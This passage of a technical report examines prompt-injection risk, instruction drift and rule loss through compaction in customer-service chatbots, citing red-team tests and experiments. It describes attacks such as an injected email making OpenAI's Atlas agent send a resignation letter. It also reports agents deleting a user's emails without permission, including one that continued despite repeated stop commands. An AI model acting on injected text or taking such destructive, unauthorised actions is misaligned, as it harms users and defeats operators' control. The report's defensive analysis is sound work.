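These tests also concentrate on indirect injection, while many customer-service attacks come from the customer. Opus 4.8 did well in Gray Swan's test but failed in 28.2% of the retail cases described earlier, which involved a persistent customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, shows similarly mixed results. Anthropic calls the model its most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection, but found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This matters in customer service because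 a thief can falsely claim to own an account.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For any small success rate p, the chance is close to 63% after 1/p attempts. An attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance if the success rate is cut to a tenth. That is a real gain if each attempt takes a person several minutes, but a much smaller one if a program can send thousands of messages overnight.

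Guo and colleagues measured how far real attempts depart from this formula. They paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini, with a bonus for success, and recorded the success rate per attempt and per task. The table compares their results, and Gray Swan's for Opus 4.5, with the formula's predictions.

| System attacked | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
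| GPT-5-Mini | 1.5% | 33 (average) | 39% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after hierarchy training | 0.4% | 52 (average) | 19% | 11.7% |
| The same, with a second model checking replies | 0.2% | 43 (average) | 8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and by the most in the last. This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed early, and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. Even so, repeated attempts raised the success rate against GPT-5-Mini from an average below 2% to over a third.

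For Opus 5, a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt. The formula gives about 13% for a hundred attempts and 74% for a thousand. Both figures are probably too high, for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from refusals could succeed more often than one who repeats a fixed list. VentureBeat cites Promptfoo tests in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

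Operators can limit the number of attempts. If a shop blocks an account after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1% chance per message succeeds about 5% of the time, though they may be able to open another account and try again. Limits work less well against indirect injection, where the attacker can spread the attempts over many victims. Sending two cents to each of 10,000 bank customers would cost €200. If the injected text worked on 1% of those who then asked about their transactions, up to 100 people would see the fake message, each having received only one suspicious payment.

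### Can it be solved?

OpenAI agrees with the NCSC that a complete solution is unlikely. Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. It also said that the nature of the attack makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging".

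The post was about Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email written by the attacking model made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and is optimistic that repeating this process will keep reducing the risk. OpenAI says it wants people to be able to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

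David C expects less from improving the model. He argues that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, which is a weaker claim than saying full mitigation is impossible. Because a model reads everything as one sequence, nobody can currently guarantee its behaviour, but this doesn't imply any particular failure rate. The low rates for Opus 5 are therefore compatible with the NCSC's position. Refuting it would require showing that no text can make a model disobey, which testing a finite number of texts can't do.

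Any guarantees come from software outside the model, as with the action sequence in CaMeL. David C recommends this approach. Developers can fix a classic confused deputy, but he thinks they cannot fix a language model, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". A developer should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and consider the worst that could result.

He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This is stricter than limiting a chatbot to the authority of the customer it serves. At bunq, the assistant would lose any payment tool once it had read a stranger's payment description, which would make it less useful in the same way as the tool-withholding designs described earlier.

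David C still recommends making attacks harder by marking data and training models, but warns against lists of forbidden phrases and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He also suggests logging failed tool calls. An attacker usually has to refine an attack over several attempts, so logging the failures may give the operator time to react before an attempt succeeds.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C advises that the system may not be a good use of a language model. A shop can probably tolerate an occasional undeserved refund for a kettle, especially if it caps the amount. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot alone decides who owns an account, because a customer may lose their account after one successful attack.

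David C fears that companies will learn about prompt injection slowly, as they did with SQL injection. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and by his account attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few were protected. Better defaults followed only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if they don't design for prompt injection from the start.

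## Long conversations: Bing Chat's turn limit and the repeating of instructions

Long conversations can make a chatbot misbehave without any attack. Microsoft found this in February 2023, about a week after it opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, when users were getting replies that sounded angry, frightened or confused. In one exchange, which Prakash (2023) quotes from the Washington Post, the bot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

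### Five turns per session

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions. A few people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft thought the model could lose track of which question it was answering in very long sessions. It also found that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, although this took a lot of prompting.

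On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn was one question and one reply. In the announcement, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft explained that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft expected the cap to affect few people because the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the cap also cut short the conversations in between, and these figures don't show how many there were.

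Users wanted longer chats back. Microsoft admitted that its internal testing hadn't typically produced such long sessions. Within days it had raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It also added a turn counter so users could see the limit coming. By 1 June the cap was 30 turns per session and 300 per day (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

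The June limit allowed conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. The company had presumably improved the chatbot in the meantime, since the early cap was meant to prevent ones that long.

It isn't clear that Bing Chat suffered from instruction drift, because neither of Microsoft's explanations mentions the system prompt losing influence. But a bot that takes on an angry user's tone has moved away from the tone its operator wanted, whatever the cause.

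### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI described a similar but much more serious weakness in ChatGPT. The company's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. By then, a California couple had sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, in which they say ChatGPT assisted, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

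OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation gets longer. This differs from an operator's rules losing influence, because those rules are text in the context window, while safety training shapes the model itself. The model doesn't change during a chat, but after hundreds of messages the text it reads may look quite unlike the conversations OpenAI used in training. Repeating the operator's system prompt wouldn't necessarily fix this.

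OpenAI has since reported progress. Later in 2025, it said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by a further 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16% in cases of harm to others. These results come from the company's own tests, which it designed to be difficult, and a percentage improvement doesn't show how many unsafe replies remain.

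### How researchers measured drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, set out to measure instruction drift without human judges. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other played the chatbot under test, each with its own system prompt. For example, the chatbot might be told to always reply in French and the simulated user to be very happy.

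The researchers then went back through the finished conversation and, at each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the chatbot's answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. Because the test questions never became part of the conversation, they couldn't remind the chatbot of its rule in later rounds.

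The team wrote 100 system prompts of this kind, covering languages, personas, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember. On average across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 Chat 70B drifted significantly from its prompt within eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

Llama 2 also gradually adopted the simulated user's instruction, even though it had seen only messages from a model following that instruction. Microsoft had noticed a similar effect with tone. In customer service, an angry or sarcastic customer might unintentionally cause a chatbot to depart from its prescribed manner.

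### The system prompt's share of attention

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model contains many attention heads, each of which does its own weighing. At step t, a head gives every token i in the context a weight α(t,i), and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens:

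π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,|s|)

where |s| is the number of tokens in the system prompt.

Suppose a head spread its attention evenly over everything in the context. A system prompt of 400 tokens would then have a share of

π(t) = 400 / t

Here t is the total number of tokens so far. The share would be 50% after 400 further tokens, 10% after 3,600 and 1% after 39,600. On this simple account, the operator's rules end up with a tiny share of the model's attention, even though every word of them is still in the context.

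In an attention head of Llama 2 7B that the researchers tracked over 12 conversations, π(t) stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one turn and the next. If attention were spread evenly, π(t) would fall with every token, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. It also seems to matter whether the new text came from the chatbot or from the person talking to it.

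The researchers offer a geometric explanation. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a direction in space. For a simplified model, the researchers prove that if the system prompt's tokens point in roughly similar directions, the chatbot's generated tokens will stay near those directions. The system prompt then keeps its share of attention. A user's message can introduce new directions and reduce that share. The explanation is only suggestive, because the proof leaves out several parts of a real language model and one of the results about user messages treats their tokens as random directions.

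Li and colleagues found that falling attention and drift happen together, but they call the causal link a hypothesis. Even the correlation is loose, because they measured drift in the 70B model and GPT-3.5 but plotted attention in one head of the smaller 7B model.

Researchers tested whether a chatbot follows its system prompt better when the model pays more attention to it. Their method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention on everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 1% becomes 10% and a share of 50% becomes about 71%, so the relative boost is largest when the prompt's share is small. The chatbot followed its instructions better with this boost. That fits the hypothesis that chatbots drift from their instructions because attention to the prompt fades, but the boost could help even if fading attention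 wasn't the original cause. Split-softmax also requires access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

### Bans that fade while required phrases survive

Some models from 2025 and 2026 drift, as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did. For *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 scripted conversations with 12 models. Each model played an assistant investigating a software fault and had to obey eight rules about the form of its replies. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a long report, which a program checked against the rules.

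Gamage recorded results for individual rules in four of the models. The table gives the share of reports that complied with the ban on bullet points and the share that included the incident number at the last turn tested.

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Incident number, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 27% | 10% | 100% |
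| Nemotron Super 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The conversations grew longer without any attack on the models, with the same request to continue the investigation at each turn. Gemma hardly ever broke a rule, so drift on this scale isn't inevitable, but Gamage couldn't establish why Gemma was different.

Gamage's conclusion that models follow bans less as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements is too broad for the data. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other bans mostly stayed above 85% in every model. Qwen left out one of the required phrases, a marker at the end of each reply, more than half the time at every length tested. These models' strong tendency to use bullet points in long reports may explain part of the result.

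Another plausible explanation, which has little to do with attention, is that the model copies its own earlier replies. A required incident number appears in those replies and gives the model many examples to follow, but obeying a ban gives it no such examples. Once the model has slipped and used bullet points, those replies stay in the context as examples of the wrong behaviour. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate this effect from fading attention.

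In this test, the model used a tool to read the rules from a file at the second turn. Text from a tool has less authority than a system prompt, so a model may well follow an operator's rules in a system prompt for longer than it followed these. Gamage also did not test bans with real consequences, such as a ban on promising refunds. In the Nvidia tests described earlier, asking a few permitted questions before the forbidden one made little difference to most models, though the build-up was much shorter.

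Still, the asymmetry could mislead an operator who monitors the chatbot. Suppose the kettle shop requires a link to its terms in every reply and forbids promises of refunds outside the policy. A dashboard that checks for the link would show perfect compliance even if the chatbot had begun to promise unauthorised refunds. The shop also has to test whether the chatbot still obeys the ban late in long conversations.

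Adding 20 descriptions of irrelevant cloud-computing tools to the context, about 10,000 tokens in all, also cut Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 73% to 50%, and Qwen's from 60% to 10%. In two other models, Gamage compared these descriptions with others of similar length that contained only monitoring vocabulary. The monitoring descriptions reduced compliance less, which suggests that content matters as well as length. Operators can act on this by removing tools the chatbot doesn't need.

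### When software drops the rule

Software that shortens long conversations can leave out rules the model needs to follow. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects only the earlier exchanges that resemble the current question to send to the model. A standing instruction, such as beginning every reply with a particular letter, hardly resembles any later question, so the system stores these instructions separately and includes them every time.

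| System | Instruction adherence score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with the full history | 5.76 |
| Selected history, no separate store of instructions | 1.95 |
| Selected history with the separate store | 8.18 |

The drop from 8.18 to 1.95 shows the effect of selection software losing a rule, not drift. The score of 5.76 is more relevant to drift because the full history still contained the instruction. The improvement to 8.18 can't be credited to the store alone, since the system also selected and compressed earlier replies.

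Hong and colleagues also found some support for the idea that a model's own earlier replies make its later ones worse. Their system scored 6.63 when it kept all of its earlier replies and 7.89 when it discarded them. The experiments used models with only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

A company chatbot shouldn't copy the part of the design in which a small classifier reads the user's messages and stores anything that looks like a standing instruction. An attacker could use this to make an injection permanent. For instance, the system would probably have stored the rule that Chris Bakke gave the Chevrolet dealer's bot and repeated it to the model at every turn. The classifier also missed about a tenth of the genuine standing instructions in a test. An operator knows its own rules in advance and can store them directly.

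### Ending the chat or cutting its history

Microsoft's cap is the simplest remedy, because a model can't drift over fifty turns if no session lasts that long. It also limits the cost of resending the history. But five turns are too few for much customer service. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) puts the average length of a simulated support conversation at 10.91 turns in its own benchmark and 29.33 in tau-bench. Even if these figures count each message as a turn, the average conversation in either benchmark would exceed Bing's original limit.

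A cap based on tokens would make more sense than one based on turns. In Gamage's data, the amount of text in the context predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. A customer who pastes in three long emails may use more of the context than one who asks ten short questions.

Gamage proposes a measure called "safe turn depth" for setting such limits and puts it at 10.6 turns for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. The name is misleading because the measure marks the point at which the model breaks the rule half the time. Mistral already broke the bullet-point ban in 27% of reports at turn 5. An operator with an important rule would need a far stricter threshold.

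Turn caps do little against deliberate attacks. In the Nvidia tests, attackers who adapted to each reply caused most of their violations by the fourth turn, within even Bing's first limit. An attacker can also open a new session and try again, unless the operator limits the number of sessions too.

A less restrictive option is to let the chat continue but send the model only the system prompt and the most recent exchanges. When Hong and colleagues tested this on conversations of more than 60 turns, sending only the last five turns cut the average response time from 27.3 to 13.9 seconds but lowered the quality score from 6.32 to 5.03 out of 10. In a shop's chat, a customer might have to repeat the order number or explain the fault again. Operators can also replace the old turns with a summary, but the summary may leave out rules.

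Starting a new conversation can also erase information that the chatbot needs for safety. OpenAI now has a separate model write short "safety summaries" when a conversation contains signs of serious danger, so that ChatGPT can use them in later chats. OpenAI rated these summaries at 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they contain some errors. A shop has an easier task, because its software can carry over the order number and claim status from its own records without relying on a model to retain them.

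### Repeating the rules and what it costs

Policy re-injection, or repeating the rules mid-conversation, lets the customer keep talking. Li and colleagues tested it by inserting the whole system prompt, hidden from the simulated user, before some or all of the user's messages. They compared it with split-softmax and classifier-free guidance, the latter of which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs.

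Repeating the instructions, split-softmax and classifier-free guidance all made Llama 2 follow its instructions better. They also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the score fell further when they were applied more strongly. At settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by about the same amount, repetition worked best late in the conversation and split-softmax worked best early on. Classifier-free guidance was very effective in the first round but less so afterwards. For most operators, repetition is the only practical method of the three, because it requires only text.

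The cost depends on what happens to the old copies. Take the kettle shop's system prompt of 1,000 tokens and exchanges of 400 tokens each. Over fifty turns, ignoring the newest question each time, the model would read the following amounts:

| Method | Tokens read over fifty turns | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only at the start | 540,000 | none |
| One extra copy each turn, with the previous copy removed | 589,000 | 9% |
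| An extra copy every ten turns, all kept | 640,000 | 19% |
| An extra copy every turn, all kept | 1,765,000 | 227% |

The software reassembles the whole text for every turn, so it can easily remove the old copy of the rules. A developer who instead appends the rules to the history each time would more than triple the bill and fill the context window much sooner.

If attention were spread evenly across the conversation, one extra copy of the rules at the fiftieth turn would raise their share only from about 5% to 9%. If repetition helps more than this increase would explain, the copy's position right before the customer's latest message probably matters too.

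Gamage recommends repeating bans at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Gamage claims that this restores compliance but reports no experiment testing it. The intervals come from the same half-failure threshold as the "safe turn depth", so they are probably too long.

Repeating instructions had mixed results against attacks in the airline and retail tests described earlier. It can restore a rule's influence after a long conversation has weakened it, but it is less likely to help when the rule still influences the model and the model accepts a customer's false reason for an exception.

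### Long-conversation reminders in Claude

Anthropic uses a form of re-injection in its own consumer apps. *System Prompts*, where Anthropic publishes the instructions for these apps, describes a "long_conversation_reminder" in the version for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. Anthropic adds the reminder to the end of the person's message to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. Claude should follow it where it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The published prompts don't apply to companies that build on Anthropic's API, so these operators have to arrange their own reminders.

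The reminders have annoyed some users. An essay in UX Magazine complains that they showed up in Claude's visible reasoning. According to the essay, they instructed Claude to stop praising ideas, look for flaws in the user's thinking and watch for symptoms of mental illness, which the writer calls "dehumanizing surveillance". This is one hostile account, and Anthropic may have changed the wording since. Still, a reminder can abruptly change how the chatbot treats someone it has been talking to for an hour.

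By this account, the objection was less to repeated instructions than to new ones added partway through. A shop could avoid much of the problem by repeating only the rules that applied from the start. A customer who had received warm, patient replies for twenty turns would then have less reason to notice a change. The shop should also assume that customers might read the reminder, as they might read the system prompt.

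Putting the reminder in the user's message is a security problem because users can type a fake one. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions, and that it should be wary of tagged text in a user's message that encourages it to act against its values. If Claude follows these instructions, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive.

An operator could adopt the same rule by writing in the system prompt that no later message will relax the refund policy. It could also send reminders as system messages. Its own server would have to add the system label, so that visitors can't forge these messages as they could on the website plugins.

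### Supplying only the current step

Another approach is to give the model fewer rules at a time. Balaji and colleagues at Observe.AI, which sells AI agents for call centres, created JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 simulated support conversations in online retail, loans and telecoms. It represents each business procedure as a chart of steps. A loan application, for instance, goes from an identity check to a credit check and a risk assessment before the decision.

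The researchers compared two ways of giving an agent this procedure. One put the whole chart into the system prompt as a long series of if-then rules, along with all the tools. The other gave the model only the instructions and tools for the current step. After each tool call, ordinary software read the result and chose the next step. If the risk tool returned "high", for example, the software replaced the prompt with the instructions for high-risk applicants.

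An agent got zero for a conversation if it missed a tool call, added one or made the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score was the share of details it entered correctly. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Situation | GPT-4o, whole procedure | GPT-4o, current step | GPT-4o-mini, whole procedure | GPT-4o-mini, current step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
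| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer can't supply a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Average across the three industries | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.437 | 0.649 |

With the current-step design, the small GPT-4o-mini did better overall than GPT-4o with the whole procedure. Neither model improved when nothing went wrong. The gain came from conversations in which a tool failed or information was missing, where agents with the whole procedure often moved on to the next step anyway. The current-step design prevented this.

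This makes it doubtful that shorter instructions were the main reason for the improvement. The current-step design also withheld the tools for later steps and used software to control when the agent moved on. An agent can't approve a loan before the risk assessment if it doesn't yet have the approval tool. For an operator, this is arguably better than a model that remembers its rules, because the order of steps no longer depends on the model's memory. But Claude 3.5 Haiku improved even when nothing went wrong, from 0.234 to 0.504, so a shorter prompt may help weaker models more directly.

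Balaji and colleagues don't report how many tokens the design saves, though the prompt for one step is shorter than the prompt for all of them. They report that the design handles over 6,000 calls a day for Observe.AI's clients. The company has an interest in a favourable result, and all four models it tested are now old. The simulated customers were cooperative, so the scores don't show whether the design resists manipulation.

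The design does solve a problem from the airline tests, in which the researchers had to select the relevant policy passages in advance. The software keeps track of which step the customer has reached, so it can supply the right passage without having to work out what a possibly dishonest customer wants.

Someone first has to turn the company's procedures into a chart, which is hard when they are vague or change often. Balaji and colleagues had a language model draft ten charts, and only four passed a unanimous review by five contact-centre workers. The charts also allow movement in one direction only, so the chatbot may have no instructions for a customer who asks about a late delivery in the middle of a refund claim. Rules that apply throughout, such as never showing one customer another's order, have to be in the prompt for every step, because a rule that appears only in the first step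 is gone once the software moves to the second.

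## Summarised conversations: experiments on rules lost in compaction

Compaction keeps a long conversation inside the context window by replacing older turns with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, it also helps maintain the quality of replies. But a language model usually writes the summary, and the model may leave out a rule that has little to do with the customer's latest question.

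### Nine tasks with a forbidden request at the end

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) is the main experiment on rules lost in compaction. Each scenario gives an AI assistant a rule early in the conversation, for example that it may email only addresses inside the company. A long series of harmless tasks follows, and the software compacts the conversation. The assistant then receives a request for something the rule forbids, such as an email to an outside lawyer. It has everything it needs to carry out the request and answers with a single tool call. A program checks that call for the forbidden effect, here an outside address, so the violation counts don't depend on another model's judgement.

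Five of the nine tasks use company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. The other four use safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Chen ran every task three times on each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs. Some conditions added hostile content to the conversation, which can also cause a summary to omit a rule.

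No model broke the rule while it was in the context window. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When they had never received the rule, they did what it forbade in 47% of runs, so one compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

| Model | Violations with no rule | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
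| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than with no rule at all. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look like normal business. But each figure comes from only 27 runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

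Chen also had a separate model check whether each summary still contained the rule. Across five of the models, and including runs with hostile content, the assistant broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary contained it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment deliberately used a tight word limit, so its 30% figure is not a forecast for an operator's own chatbot. But the experiment compacted each conversation only once, and in a separate test violations reached 78% after four rounds.

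The average hides a large difference between the two kinds of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for safety norms. Training already covers the safety norms, so losing the written rule matters less. The kettle shop's refund rules are all company-specific. If the shop tested its chatbot after compaction only with dangerous requests, it would probably conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

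### Swapping the model that writes the summary

GLM's perfect score might mean that GLM is unusually good at obeying rules, or that it writes good summaries. To find out which, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company-specific tasks. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
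|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in about half the runs when it worked from another model's summary, and even DeepSeek mostly followed it when it worked from GLM's. So GLM's good result came mainly from its summaries. Chen concludes that the failure comes from the summariser, not the acting model. That is mostly right, but the top row ranges from 33% to 93%, so the acting model also matters once the rule is missing from the summary. Each cell has only 15 runs.

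Another test supports the explanation. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM also never broke the rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone wasn't the cause here, although a much longer conversation might have weakened the rule as well.

The choice of summariser is therefore a policy decision as well as a question of cost. Microsoft's *Compaction*, in its Agent Framework documentation, recommends a smaller, cheaper model for summaries. The framework's default instructions to that model are to preserve key facts, decisions, user preferences and tool results. Rules aren't on that list, though developers can change the instructions.

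### System messages and everything else

The most important result for chatbots concerns where the rules were stored. Chen gave three models the same company-specific rules through four channels and then compacted the conversation.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |

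Putting rules in the system message worked so well because the software did not summarise that message. Microsoft's framework never summarises it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes the same behaviour in Inspect, the institute's tool for testing models.

A customer-service bot with its whole policy in the system prompt is therefore fairly safe from this fault, provided that its software preserves system messages. The kettle shop's bot is set up this way, and so are the support agents in tau²-bench, which receive the company's policy in a developer message (*Cortex*, 2026). The design that supplies only the current step should also be safe, because ordinary software inserts the instructions afresh each time.

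Other bots look up their rules during the conversation. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose support agent has to find policies in 698 documents, and the average task requires about 19 of them. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet might ask the agent to freeze a card when the documents require it to cancel the card. The researchers didn't test compaction, but policies found by searching usually reach the model as tool results, which Chen found to be unprotected. The agent can search again after a compaction, but only if the model detects that it needs to.

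Bots of this kind may also need compaction sooner. On a Microsoft forum, hok yan tam (2026) complained in *How to configure Thread Truncation / Compaction Strategy for Azure AI Foundry Agents?* that retrieved passages stayed in the history and made the context balloon after just a few questions.

Customers also set rules in ordinary user messages, such as not cancelling an order until the replacement has arrived. The best-known incident of this type involved a personal assistant called OpenClaw. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told the AI agent to ask before acting on her email, and it started deleting her inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said the inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This may not be the whole explanation, because the AI Incident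 Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent also carried on despite repeated commands to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the problem in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to do nothing until told, let the conversation grow to 100,000 tokens, compacted it and sent a message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The instruction to wait was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%, close to Chen's figure) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept the instruction.

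### When a missing rule does no harm

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found much less cause for concern in customer-service conversations. It examined records of 90 simulated airline, retail and telecoms support tasks. None needed compaction, because the material that competed for space never filled more than 4.4% of the space available.

Santos-Grueiro then artificially reduced the available space. Rules in the protected system position survived at every size tested. When the same rules were in an early ordinary message, one of the context managers dropped them once the material filled 75% of the space. This result is consistent with Chen's comparison of channels.

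But when Santos-Grueiro ran 90 tests on five models, including cases with missing or damaged rules, no model proposed a forbidden action, probably because the final request was neutral. By contrast, the last message in Chen's scenarios asked for what the rule prohibited, and deleting emails was the obvious next step in the inbox test.

A support bot's risk therefore depends on what customers ask for. Losing a refund rule has no effect while a customer is asking about delivery times, but many customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, often in good faith.

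### Pinning the rules

In Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, the software stores the rules word for word outside the summary and puts them back after every compaction. It also checks that the new context contains them. This resembles repeating the rules in an uncompacted conversation, except that compaction has removed the original copy.

Pinning reduced violations to 0% on all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. Pinning also didn't make the models overcautious. When Chen tested permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit, the models completed 99% of them with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation but not pinned.

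Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, similarly reloads the project's main instruction file after compaction. Rules that loaded only because Claude opened a particular file are summarised with the rest of the conversation, so Anthropic advises developers to move any rule that must persist into the main file.

Asking for better summaries is less reliable than keeping a separate list of instructions. Wang and colleagues found that the summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of users' instructions on average. Telling the summariser to look for instructions helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in ordinary chat conversations. A small separate model that read each user message and maintained a list of instructions kept 90%.

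That suits instructions from customers, which the operator can't know in advance. But a customer could add a "rule" that grants a discount, so nothing on the list should override the operator's policy.

### Where pinning still fails

Chen tried to break the defence. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text did not weaken it. A false notice that the policy had ended, placed in a tool result and then summarised, worked 2% of the time. But a recent, not yet compacted, fake operator message saying that it replaced the pinned rules raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rules as coming from the operator and not open to change in conversation reduced this to 10%.

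Pinning can't solve this, because it only ensures the rule is present. The model may still act on a message that falsely claims to change the rule, which is ordinary prompt injection. Chen thinks a full solution needs a channel outside the text for the operator's authority. The payment software could be that channel for the kettle shop's refund limit.

A long list of pinned rules may also not fit. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases with very little space for rules, and in 25 of them simple pinning continued with an incomplete set of rules, without warning. A check before each call to the model fixed this by stopping whenever the full set didn't fit. A shop could pass those conversations to a person, though it should rarely have to with a context window of 100,000 tokens or more.

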